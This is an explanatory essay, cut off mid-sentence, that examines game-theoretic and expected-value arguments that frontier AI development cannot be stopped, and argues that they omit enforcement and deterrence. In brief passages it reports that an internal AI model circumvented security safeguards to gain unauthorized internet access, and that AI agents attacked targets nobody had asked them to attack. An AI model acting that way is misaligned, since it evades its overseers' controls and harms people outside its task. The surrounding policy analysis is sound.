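# Why formal arguments that AI development cannot be stopped tend to omit enforcement and deterrence

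## What the claim that AI cannot be stopped says

Frontier AI development is the training of the most capable general-purpose AI models. A few companies do this work, most of them in the United States and China. Critics have asked them to stop, pause or slow down since at least 2023, and in 2026 several of the companies' chief executives also asked for a slower pace. The usual reply is that holding back would be pointless because a rival would continue, so stopping would only change who wins.

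Some people support the claim that AI cannot be stopped with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, or by adding up expected gains and losses. An impossibility argument is a formal argument of this kind that concludes that restraint on frontier AI cannot hold because each actor gains by going ahead. Its success depends a good deal on whether anyone would notice a party breaking an agreement and what would happen to that party next.

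In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case at length in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all domains, to give its owner a decisive military advantage, perhaps even the power to destroy a rival's nuclear forces in a first strike. He thinks a lead of months could be enough. He compares this to the Gulf War, in which a coalition with a technological lead of decades defeated the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war.

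His case against a safety treaty is that governments will take the dangers seriously only once they grasp how powerful the technology is, and by then they will also grasp what it means to come second. Each will then have a reason to race and to fear that the other will. He thinks "breakout", an arms-control term for a secret advance by a party that has agreed to hold back, is "too easy". He limits this claim to a tight race and the early period around superintelligence, and he calls the odds of a good treaty slim. He also wants the United States to build a lead large enough to give up part of it for safety, and to use that lead to enforce safety norms on everyone else. He therefore accepts enforcement by a dominant power, even though he rejects a bargain between equals. His passage on treaties gives no figure for the chance of catching a breakout or for the loss that would follow.

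Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, holds a milder view. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build it first, its benefits are great, and careful developers can make it safe. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that careful developers could not make AI safe. Only the first reason bears on whether a stop could work, and only if authoritarian states would carry on regardless. The other two are reasons not to want a stop.

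President Donald Trump put the claim briefly when he told reporters in September 2026, "Whoever wins AI, wins" (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*).

The fear of losing a lead has some basis in fact. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds a year (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). If he is right, an American leader that stopped alone for two years would probably lose its lead.

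### Stopping, pausing and slowing

"AI cannot be stopped" can mean that no ban would last forever, that no pause would last several years, or that nobody can even slow the work down. These claims need different evidence. A worldwide ban with a 2% chance of collapsing each year would have about an 82% chance of lasting ten years and a 13% chance of lasting a hundred. An argument that every ban will eventually fail therefore doesn't show that a ten-year pause would fail.

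Amodei thinks stopping and pausing are infeasible and argues for slowing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the September essay that came before the one quoted above, he described "pacing" as giving companies adequate time to align and safeguard their models while training continues. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* had earlier proposed a conditional pause, which developers would make together when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Everyday usage blurs the difference between a pause and a slowdown. When Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, StanislavKrym's forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) called this a pause, although a delay of that length to one company's next model is a slowdown.

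The claim that no actor will stop alone is also different from the claim that no agreement can hold. A shopkeeper who would lose customers by closing alone on Sundays may gladly vote for a law that closes every shop. Evidence that companies are afraid to stop alone is therefore not evidence that a binding agreement would fail, and that fear may even explain why they ask for one.

Two companies have each slowed down alone, contrary to the claim that none will. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September 2026, after an internal model circumvented security safeguards to gain unauthorized internet access. Anthropic delayed training in November without an incident to prompt it. Both companies acknowledged that slowing down weakens their competitive position. Neither delay shows whether a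 company would hold back long enough to lose that position.

### The dispute over pacing in 2026

Amodei's September essay turned a long-running argument into a public quarrel. He wrote that two things had convinced him: AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. His plan had three steps. First, each company would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with employee-like access who check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Companies in democracies would then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could check compliance.

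Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day and promised to match the commitment. Elon Musk of xAI also agreed. Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier companies had signed a statement asking for the tools to pace automated AI development (Leicht and Singer, 2026, *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*). In his second essay, in November, Amodei added an outline for legislation that included speed limits on AI that improves itself. He noted that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had by then advocated steps similar to embedded evaluation across the industry.

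Opponents of the plan gave different reasons. Trump called the danger a hoax. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, suspected "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established firms from newer rivals, and told the companies they didn't need permission to slow down. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) wrote that nothing about the AI future is inevitable, but questioned whether the industry should police itself. Karpf also pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race it wanted to slow.

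The hardest objection concerns China. Amodei wrote that pacing AI development globally would need China's cooperation, and in the same essay asked Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. Castillo and Chan (2026) reported in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* that a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson responded by warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". European governments said that halting AI was not an option, Hsiao (2026) reported in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*.

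These replies fit the prediction that rivals will not hold back. They are weak evidence that no agreement could ever hold, because Beijing was answering an offer that came with a demand to keep it behind. Scott Singer, of Leicht and Singer, thinks the refusal probably reflects present geopolitics and may change once Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution doubts that the two countries are racing at all. He said in an interview in Douthat (2026), *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, that they have very different goals for AI.

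### Payoffs and games

Game theorists describe a situation by its payoffs, numbers that represent how much each player values each outcome. When outcomes are uncertain, they compare choices by expected value, which is the sum of each possible payoff multiplied by its probability. For example, a developer might be able to hold back and receive 3 for certain, or go ahead with a 60% chance of gaining 10 and a 40% chance of losing 5.

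| Choice | If it goes well | If it goes badly | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Go ahead | 10 (60%) | −5 (40%) | 6 − 2 = 4 |

Going ahead is better, by 4 to 3. At even odds of success its expected value drops to 2.5, and holding back is better.

The next table adds a rival. Developers A and B have agreed to hold back, and each chooses whether to keep the deal. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

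| | B holds back | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A goes ahead | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by going ahead whether B holds back (5 against 3) or goes ahead (1 against 0). This makes going ahead A's dominant strategy and, by symmetry, B's. Both therefore end up with 1, although each would get 3 if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Its only equilibrium is for both to go ahead, because that is the only outcome in which neither player can gain by changing only their own choice.

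The payoff for going ahead alone could be 2 instead of 5, perhaps because a developer fears losing control of what it builds, with every other number unchanged.

| | B holds back | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A goes ahead | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A should hold back if B does (for a payoff of 3 rather than 2) and go ahead if B does (1 rather than 0). This is a stag hunt, a type of coordination game. It has two equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both go ahead, so the players' trust in each other matters. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, A expects 3*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from going ahead, so it should hold back if *p* is more than one half.

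Which of these two tables applies depends on facts about the world. If going ahead alone brings the decisive military advantage that Aschenbrenner describes, the payoff for doing so rises and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A serious chance that the winner loses control of its own system lowers that payoff and may make the game a stag hunt.

In both tables, each player chooses only once. In a repeated game, the players meet again and can respond to what happened before. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, B could hold back until A breaks the deal, then go ahead in every later round. These are A's payoffs in the first three rounds if B does this.

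| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A keeps the deal | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| A breaks it in round 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 7 |

If A breaks the deal, it gains 2 immediately but loses 2 in every later round. Let *d* be the weight, between 0 and 1, that A gives to the next round compared with this one, including the chance that there is no next round. Keeping the deal forever is worth 3/(1 − *d*), and breaking it is worth 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*), so keeping it is at least as good whenever *d* is one half or more. This result requires a game with no known last round. In a known last round, A would break the deal because it would have no later payoffs to lose. Both sides would expect this, so the deal would also fail in the round before, and so on back to the first.

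The folk theorem generalizes the example by showing that patient players can sustain cooperation by threatening future punishment, even if each would do better to cheat in a single round whatever the others do. Cooperation is possible but not guaranteed, because endless racing is also an equilibrium of the same repeated game. Two of the theorem's conditions matter a great deal for AI. B must be able to tell that A has broken the deal, and there must be later rounds in which B can respond. If a few months' lead settles everything, as Aschenbrenner fears, a single breach could end the game before B can punish it.

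### What the simple tables lack

The one-round tables have no entry for an inspector or a fine. To include enforcement, they would need terms for detection probability, penalties and verification. Detection probability is the chance that someone finds a breakout in time to respond. Penalties are the losses that follow, such as sanctions, a cut-off of chips or the collapse of the deal itself. Multiplying the loss by the detection probability gives the expected penalty, which a party tempted to cheat should subtract from its gain. Verification means checking, by agreed or national means, that a party keeps to a rule. It raises the detection probability and lets an honest party prove its honesty, which players in a stag hunt need. Leicht and Singer list a way to evaluate compliance among the requirements for pacing, though Singer describes the science of verification as nascent.

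Norm internalization is the process by which people come to avoid an act because they think it is wrong, even when they are unlikely to be punished for it. An engineer or minister who has come to see defecting that way values it at less than the 5 assigned in the prisoner's dilemma.

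## The argument from one developer's expected reward

The simplest impossibility argument doesn't need a rival. It concerns one company deciding whether to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can. The company goes ahead whenever its chance of success times the reward exceeds its expected cost of failure. The reward for AGI is enormous, so every company that can try will try, and a moratorium only drives the work underground. The argument circulates in online discussions, and the notation here is a reconstruction:

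*pR* − (1 − *p*)*c* > 0

In this formula, *p* is the chance that the project succeeds, *R* is what the company gains if it does, and *c* is what the company loses if it doesn't. If *p* is 0.1, *R* is 100 and *c* is 5, the project's expected value is 10 − 4.5 = 5.5, so the company goes ahead. The project is worth starting whenever *p* is greater than *c*/(*R* + *c*), which is just under 5% here. Proponents therefore expect research to reinforce itself, because it raises *p* and a higher *p* makes more research worthwhile.

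The arithmetic is right, but it leaves out the chance of being caught. A bank robber who risks 5 on tools and preparation for a 10% chance of stealing 100 faces the same calculation. By this reasoning, no law could stop the robbery or any other act with a large enough reward, yet laws do stop people from doing rewarding things.

A defender could answer that *c* already covers every bad consequence of failure, including fines and prison. The inequality is then sound, but a moratorium would raise *c*, and the argument doesn't establish that *c* must stay small. In the example, raising *c* from 5 to 12 is enough to make the project a losing bet.

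The claim about going underground has a similar gap. A company working in secret can't recruit openly, raise money from ordinary investors or sell early versions of its product. If secrecy halves its chance of success, the project is worth only 0.25. If secrecy also doubles the cost of failure, the project is worth −4.5, even without any fines. In *Differential Technology Development* (2024), a review of attempts to ban or control technologies, the philosopher Anders Sandberg concluded that bans affect research and commerce more than they affect the technologies themselves. Researchers mostly work in the open, for organisations that try to obey the law, and businesses avoid lawsuits. He added that bans do little to restrain private researchers such as hackers.

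The essay *AI pause will likely backfire* makes a more careful version of the claim. It argues that a pause would push some research underground and into countries with looser rules, and lists this as one of three ways a pause could make a catastrophe more likely. That could be true even if the total amount of research fell. It is a reason to doubt that a pause is wise, whereas the impossibility argument holds only if companies would keep developing AI despite a pause.

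### When only failures pay the penalty

A defender can repair the argument by adding a penalty and then limiting who pays it. On this view, a company that succeeds in building AGI becomes too powerful for the law to touch, so the government can punish only the companies that fail. If the government finds a failed project with probability *q* and imposes a penalty *F*, the project is worth:

*pR* − (1 − *p*)(*c* + *qF*)

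With the earlier numbers, a *q* of 0.5 and an *F* of 20, this comes to 10 − 0.9 × 15 = −3.5, so the company should stay out. A moratorium can therefore deter a company even when success makes the law void.

The penalty needed to deter a company depends on *p*, its chance of success. A penalty of 20 stops deterring once *p* passes about 13%. For any *p* below 1, a large enough penalty would still work, but the size needed grows without limit as *p* nears 1, because a company that is certain to succeed never faces the penalty.

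The repair also assumes that detection never interrupts a project that would have succeeded. Suppose instead that the authorities have an even chance of finding the project before it is finished. If they find it, they close it down and impose the penalty, and the company also loses *c*. Otherwise, the company pays no penalty. The table compares the penalties needed to make the project not worth starting, with *R* at 100 and *c* at 5.

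| Chance of success if nobody interferes | Penalty needed if only failures pay (*q* = 0.5) | Penalty needed if detection stops the project (even chance) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.2 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 190 | 42.5 |
| 90% | 1,790 | 84.5 |
| 99% | 19,790 | 94 |

At a 99% chance of success, the penalty needed falls from almost 200 times the prize to slightly less than the prize. Interruption lowers it this much because it takes away the reward as well as adding a cost. Detection doesn't have to be close to certain either. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models agreements between countries to restrain AI, gives a worked example in which a 32% chance of catching a secret advance in time is enough to cancel the gain from attempting it.

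So the repaired argument rules out deterrence by any penalty, however large, only if success is certain and nobody can interrupt the project. In practice, deterrence can fail even when those conditions aren't met, because a company can't pay a fine larger than everything it owns. Prison sentences for directors would raise the maximum penalty somewhat. A defender of the argument could also assume that *R* is so large that no feasible penalty would offset it, but that assumption needs its own evidence.

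Success also probably would not make the law unenforceable. The police could still arrest the staff of a company that had just built AGI, and the government could still disconnect its data centres from the grid. The assumption is more plausible for superintelligence, particularly if it brings the decisive advantage that Aschenbrenner expects. Even then, the government might still be able to enforce the law for some time after the company succeeded.

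### One developer among many

A better reply for defenders of the argument is that a ban on AGI has to prevent every success, because one might be enough to defeat its purpose. Ordinary law enforcement only has to reduce the rate of a crime, for example by halving burglaries in a city. Whether a ban works therefore depends on how likely it is that anyone goes ahead despite it.

Let *p* now be the chance that each of *n* actors goes ahead, rather than the chance that a project succeeds. Each actor holds back with probability 1 − *p*. If they decide independently, all of them hold back with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is:

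1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each of 20 actors has a 10% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 88%. The many-actors version is persuasive mainly because the ban will probably fail even though each actor will probably hold back. If each actor's chance is 1%, the overall chance falls to 18%. Penalties and inspections can lower each actor's chance, *p*, and control over scarce equipment can lower the number of actors, *n*. With five actors at 1% each, the overall chance is about 5%.

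These percentages depend on the period they cover. If 1% is each actor's chance per year, the 18% applies to a single year, and over ten years the chance that at least one of the 20 goes ahead is 87%. Keeping the ten-year total at 18% would require a yearly chance of about 0.1% per actor. A long ban therefore needs much better enforcement than a short pause, and even better enforcement if falling costs let more actors join in.

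The formula also counts every attempt as a success. If each of the 20 actors has a 10% chance of trying, but inspectors stop nine attempts in ten, each actor has a 1% chance of completing a project. The chance that anyone finishes then falls from 88% to 18%, even if the ban deters nobody.

Independence is a strong assumption too. AI developers read much of the same research and buy chips from a few suppliers, and those in one country are subject to the same laws. In the extreme case, where all 20 make the same choice for the same reasons, the chance that someone goes ahead is only 10%. An effective inspectorate would make the actors' choices less independent, since evidence that it catches cheats would discourage all of them at once. A weak one could encourage all of them at once if they learned of its weakness together.

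### The unilateralist's curse

The many-actors version doesn't depend on greed. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) applies the same formula to people who want only the common good. In its model, each of several agents can take a step that affects everybody, but nobody knows the step's true value. Each agent estimates it independently, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. A harmful step still happens if even one agent overestimates its value enough to think it is positive.

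One of their examples is geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. In it, twenty countries can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide that the risks are too great, but the twentieth disagrees and cools the planet anyway. They also give a real case, the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have brought them there in the mid-nineteenth century, and in 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin did, thinking that a few could do little harm. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

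If the true value of the step is −1 and the agents' errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, a single agent wrongly acts about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent acts is about 50% with four agents and 97% with twenty. Even if the agents' average estimate is very accurate, the step is taken whenever the highest estimate is positive.

Because developers disagree about how dangerous frontier AI is, the unilateralist's curse suggests that someone will continue even if every developer means well, which supports the impossibility argument. The right remedy depends on why developers continue. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models a race driven by self-interest, in which making developers privately liable for harm can deter unsafe deployment. Liability would do less to stop a sincere optimist, who expects no harm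 and therefore no damages to pay.

Bostrom and colleagues proposed a "principle of conformity" rather than concluding that harmful steps are inevitable. Under this principle, agents become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. They could share their evidence before deciding. They could also act only when their own estimate of the action's value is well above zero, as a sensible bidder at an auction bids less than the item seems to be worth because the winner is often the person who overestimated it most. In one of the paper's examples, each agent in a group of two should act only if its own estimate is above 0.54. In a group of four, the threshold rises to 1.

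A group can also leave the decision to a law or a vote. With five agents and the same assumptions as before, someone wrongly acts 58% of the time if each decides alone, but a majority would wrongly approve the step only about 3% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of American microbiologists who agreed in 1974 to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where scientists broadly agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. The pause was short and expected to end, and the people involved shared a profession.

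But a vote changes the outcome only if the losers obey it. Bostrom and colleagues define a successful policy as one that would remove the bias if every agent followed it, and their model has no inspector and no penalty for an agent who doesn't. An optimist who believes the majority is wrong has a reason to defy the vote. Bostrom and colleagues come close to this problem when they imagine a country that intends to press ahead whatever the vote. They suggest that the others might exclude it from voting, partly as an incentive to comply, but losing the right to vote would matter little to a country that planned to ignore the result. Their argument for restraint therefore omits enforcement and deterrence, as does the argument against it.

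Two other points in the paper support the impossibility argument. National laws can move the curse up to the level of countries, because the country with the most favorable view of a technology is the one most likely to allow it. The curse also works in reverse wherever any one party can block a joint decision. A treaty that every signatory must ratify can fail because one government is too pessimistic about it. But if one supplier controlled something that every AI developer needed, that supplier could impose restraint alone.

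Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepted the mathematics but doubted that the curse goes unchecked in most of public life. Many cities could afford to start a geoengineering project, yet he thought it very unlikely that one would do so over the objections of the rest of the world. Governments have built institutions to handle such conflicts, and the long negotiations before an international agreement also lead the parties to share what they know. He expected the curse to matter most where these protections are missing, as with rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he put future AI in all three groups. If he is right, the high figures from the formula apply to a world without effective institutions. AI development may begin under those conditions, but effective institutions could still be built.

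Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not support their principle, since progress has often come from mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed. The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this concession central to its case against them. The history of mavericks is a serious objection to discouraging independent action in general, but it is irrelevant to whether governments could prevent a particular action if they chose to.

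### The technological completion conjecture

The many-actors version resembles a well-known idea about technology as a whole, which *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) calls the technological completion conjecture. The conjecture is that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology".

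The condition refers to science and technology as a whole, so a ban on frontier AI that left other research alone would still satisfy it. The conjecture therefore implies that the banned capability would eventually be developed. Bostrom reasons that general progress makes neglected technologies easier to develop. Better instruments and theory may open an indirect route, or make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. For AI, cheaper computing and more efficient training methods could have this effect, and would make a fixed set of rules harder to enforce every year.

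Bostrom presented this as a conjecture and described two ways it could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach even with unlimited effort. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research elsewhere continued. A permanent and effective ban would be an example of the second, so anyone who uses the conjecture to show that such a ban must fail is assuming what they need to prove.

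The conjecture also has no time limit, so a ten-year pause would be consistent with it. Sandberg sums up the conjecture as the idea that somebody will eventually do whatever is doable, and his example is Charles Babbage's mechanical calculator. Babbage conceived it in the 1820s, and engineers had built most of it by 1991, although Sandberg notes that the workshops of Babbage's day could probably have made the parts. If so, the machine went unbuilt for more than 160 years even though it was feasible and nobody had forbidden it.

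The completion conjecture also doesn't fix the order in which technologies arrive, so it is compatible with delaying a dangerous technology until people have developed defences against it. The Cosmos Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI and philosophy, published an essay criticising a much stronger claim, that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever it chooses now. The essay calls this view "technocalvinism", after the Calvinist doctrine that God has decided in advance who will be saved. Bostrom also points out that obtaining a capability doesn't mean using it.

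Sandberg's review suggests that bans tend to work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when a single authority decides and enforces. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, when the incentives are strong, or when many parties are involved. Training frontier AI models takes large data centres, which makes a ban more likely to work, but demand is very strong and no single authority covers every developer. Sandberg found that no ban had prevented every violation, and expects that somebody will eventually develop deadly technologies that need little equipment, whatever the law. That prediction would apply to frontier AI only if training it came to need much less equipment than it does now.

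A decade after introducing the conjecture, Bostrom considered in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) what would follow if some future invention were destructive enough to devastate civilisation by default. He thought giving up technological development altogether was unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe. But he saw value in holding back particular dangerous lines of research, and in gaining a little time even if every technology arrives eventually.

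Bostrom's argument depends on enforcement. The danger he describes arises in a "semi-anarchic default condition", in which governments have limited power to police individuals and to make one another cooperate. He argues that a general solution would require far more of both powers, and acknowledges that these could have serious drawbacks. Penalties alone wouldn't stop the few people who would destroy civilisation at any cost to themselves, even if the authorities were certain to catch them. The company in the expected-reward argument differs from these people because it goes ahead only when its expected reward is positive.

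## The argument from a race between two countries

A government that stopped every AI company on its own territory would still face companies abroad. The mathematical version of this worry began with *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models a race between research teams. Each team gets a random level of capability and chooses how much care to take over safety. Care slows a team down, and the first team to finish wins. The winner's safety level, between 0 and 1, is the chance that its AI works instead of causing a disaster. Suppose that skipping all precautions can make up for the largest possible gap in capability, that no team knows any team's capability, not even its own, and that each team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The risk of disaster is then 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If two teams mind each other's success only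 half as much, both take full precautions. If two teams that think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster learn both teams' capabilities, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, which is a problem for proposals to have inspectors report on each side's progress. Teams in the model cannot stop, and they face no penalty for skimping on safety except the risk itself.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models competition between AI companies. In the model, three racing companies get through the period of fastest progress in 18 months, while a common rule on research would stretch it to 69 months. Each company gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. Restraint by one company achieves much less than a common rule. The comparison assumes that the companies follow the rule and does not test whether they would.

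### RAND's two-country model

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, applied this reasoning to governments in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In their model, two countries simultaneously choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that takes resources away from safety. Exactly one country then builds AGI. It receives *A*, and the other receives *B*, which is normally smaller, from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still wins with probability *x*, which is below one half. Acceleration by either country also reduces both countries’ payoffs by *c*, which covers dangers such as losing control of the AGI or a war between great powers.

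The table shows one country's expected payoffs. The formulas are RAND's, and the numbers are illustrative, with *A* = 100, *B* = 20, *x* = 0.3 and *c* = 10.

| | Rival keeps to the baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to the baseline | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* = 60 | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* = 34 |
| Accelerate | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* = 66 | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* = 50 |

Accelerating raises a country's chance of winning by 0.5 − *x* whatever its rival does. Here the chance goes from 50% to 70% against a slow rival, and from 30% to 50% against a fast one. Winning is worth *A* − *B* more than losing, so the extra chance is worth 0.2 × 80 = 16. Against a slow rival, a country that accelerates also brings the cost *c* on itself, so it accelerates only if:

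(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

If the rival accelerates, both countries bear *c* anyway, so a country gains the full 16 by accelerating too. When the inequality holds, as it does here, accelerating is the dominant strategy and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is above 16, the game becomes a coordination game, in which each country does best by matching the other.

This is a valid argument that two countries may race although both would prefer not to. Restraint in this model means declining to speed up, and someone builds AGI in every cell of the table, so the argument is not about stopping.

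Some changes would end the dilemma without any enforcement. If the winner shared enough of the benefits to raise *B* from 20 to 60, the extra chance of winning would be worth 8, which is less than *c*, though the loser would have to trust the winner's promise to share. If accelerating gave a smaller advantage, with *x* at 0.45, the extra chance of winning would be worth only 4.

Even in the coordination game, a country should hold back only if it is quite confident that its rival will too. The confidence required is 16 divided by *c*, which is 80% when *c* is 20 and falls to 50% only when *c* reaches 32.

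### When the countries can respond

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries invest round after round until one of them builds AGI. Each round may end without AGI, in which case both countries collect an interim return from ordinary progress in AI.

In one version, each country picks a single pace for the whole race, and small differences in the returns it earns each round before AGI arrives can outweigh the prize. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the numbers above make mutual restraint an equilibrium when a country earns at least 0.67 more per round if both hold back than if it accelerates alone. Restraint would have to be more profitable than speed before AGI arrives, which seems unlikely if faster development also brings better products to market sooner.

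In another version, the countries can react, and if either one accelerates, both then accelerate for good. If the interim returns are zero, a country that breaks the deal can expect 66 if AGI arrives in that round and 50 if it doesn't, compared with 60 if it keeps the deal. Breaking the deal is therefore the better choice only if AGI has more than a 62.5% chance of arriving before the other country reacts. If the chance were 10% a month, the deal would hold if the other country took nine months to react, but not if it took ten.

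The only punishment in this game is that the other side races too. The threat is believable, because a country whose rival has accelerated gets 50 by following and 34 by staying slow. But the only harm to the cheat from racing together is *c*, a danger it was already willing to create. A government that thinks *c* is close to zero has nothing to fear from the threat. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the threat depends on detection, but in their equations each country always knows what the other did in the previous round.

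### Adding a penalty

Suppose a country that accelerates also faces an outside penalty, such as losing its supply of advanced chips. RAND's model has no such penalty, so the following example adds one to the one-round game and keeps the same numbers.

| Expected penalty | Gain from accelerating if the rival holds back | Gain from accelerating if the rival accelerates | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
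| 0 | 6 | 16 | Both accelerate |
| 8 | −2 | 8 | Both hold back, or both accelerate |
| 20 | −14 | −4 | Both hold back |

An expected penalty above 6 makes mutual restraint an equilibrium, and one above 16 means that mutual racing no longer is one. If the chance of detection is one half, a country that is caught would have to lose more than 12 to meet the first threshold and more than 32 to meet the second. For comparison, winning the race is worth 80 more than losing it.

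To remove the racing equilibrium, a penalty must apply even when both countries race. The rival can't supply that penalty by threatening to race, because it is already racing. Chip suppliers or other governments could supply it if they were willing to punish both countries at once. If they punished only a country that raced while the other held back, mutual restraint would still become an equilibrium, but each country would have to trust the other to choose it.

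### Raising the cost of catastrophe

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a hopeful result without relying on any penalty. It responds to critics who say that a moratorium on superintelligence goes against each state's self-interest. One such critic, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that a moratorium would give China an enormous advantage.

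Roussel and colleagues model two states that each choose to race or to pause. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses is safe but gives up speed. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a safe rival is worth 1 minus the "winner's advantage", so an advantage of 1 leaves the loser with nothing. A catastrophe means a loss of *C* for both states, and *C* can be greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues had treated a disaster as no worse than losing to a bitter enemy. The model also includes an uncertainty term, which determines how reliably the leading state wins.

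The states' choices depend on how large *C* is. Take two equally capable states, with a winner's advantage of 1 and uncertainty of 0.1. If one pauses, the other can raise its chance of winning from 50% to 82% by racing. When *C* is below about 1.6 times the value of winning, that gain is worth the risk and both states race, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, which they call Trust. Above about 8.9 times, pausing is best whatever the rival does, which they call Safe Harmony.

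Both thresholds fall when winning matters less or when the outcome is less predictable. The table applies the paper's formulas to the three settings the paper maps, again for equally capable states.

| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty | Mutual pausing is stable above | Pausing is best whatever the rival does above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

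The fourth world, Subversion, arises when one state is well ahead. The leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up. With the first row's settings, a leader that would win 95% of the time under equal precautions pauses even if a catastrophe does it no harm beyond the lost prize. The laggard keeps racing until *C* reaches about 3.9. In this model, a large lead gives the leader room to be careful, as Aschenbrenner hoped it would for the United States, but it doesn't make the laggard careful too.

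The "pause" here is also milder than the word suggests, because when both states pause, one of them still wins superintelligence safely. A state that pauses while its rival races keeps an 18% chance of winning, and by winning it would prevent the catastrophe. A high enough *C* can therefore make pausing a state's best choice whatever its rival does. If pausing meant really stopping, the state could not win, and the 8.9 threshold would disappear. In RAND's model, both countries bear *c* once either has accelerated, whoever wins, so no value of *c* makes holding back the best response to a racing rival.

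Roussel and colleagues believe that the perceived cost of losing control is rising. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. These are weak evidence of how governments perceive that cost, which is what matters in their model. A poll in which 61% of Americans said that AI poses risks to humanity doesn't show how a head of government weighs those risks against losing to China. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay for general readers from KU Leuven's Chair Ethics and AI, they accept that current investment and rhetoric suggest that the major powers still think racing is worth it. They also accept that problems of trust and verification might prevent a mutual pause even if the perceived cost were high enough.

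### Prisoner's dilemma or coordination game

In a similar online dispute in 2026, a writer named Hunter Ash argued that superintelligence is unlike nuclear weapons, because a country can build a bomb without using it, whereas building superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act. A country that held back therefore couldn't retaliate after its rival succeeded. Ash thought deterrence would fail unless the chance of doom was well above 50%. Ash also considered a treaty nearly impossible to enforce, but left that claim for another post.

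A forum post by a philosophy teacher, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, replied with a simple model. If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing changes. A side that builds it alone gains *W* if it keeps control and loses *D* if it doesn't. Building alone is a bad bet, and the game is a stag hunt, when the chance of losing control is greater than:

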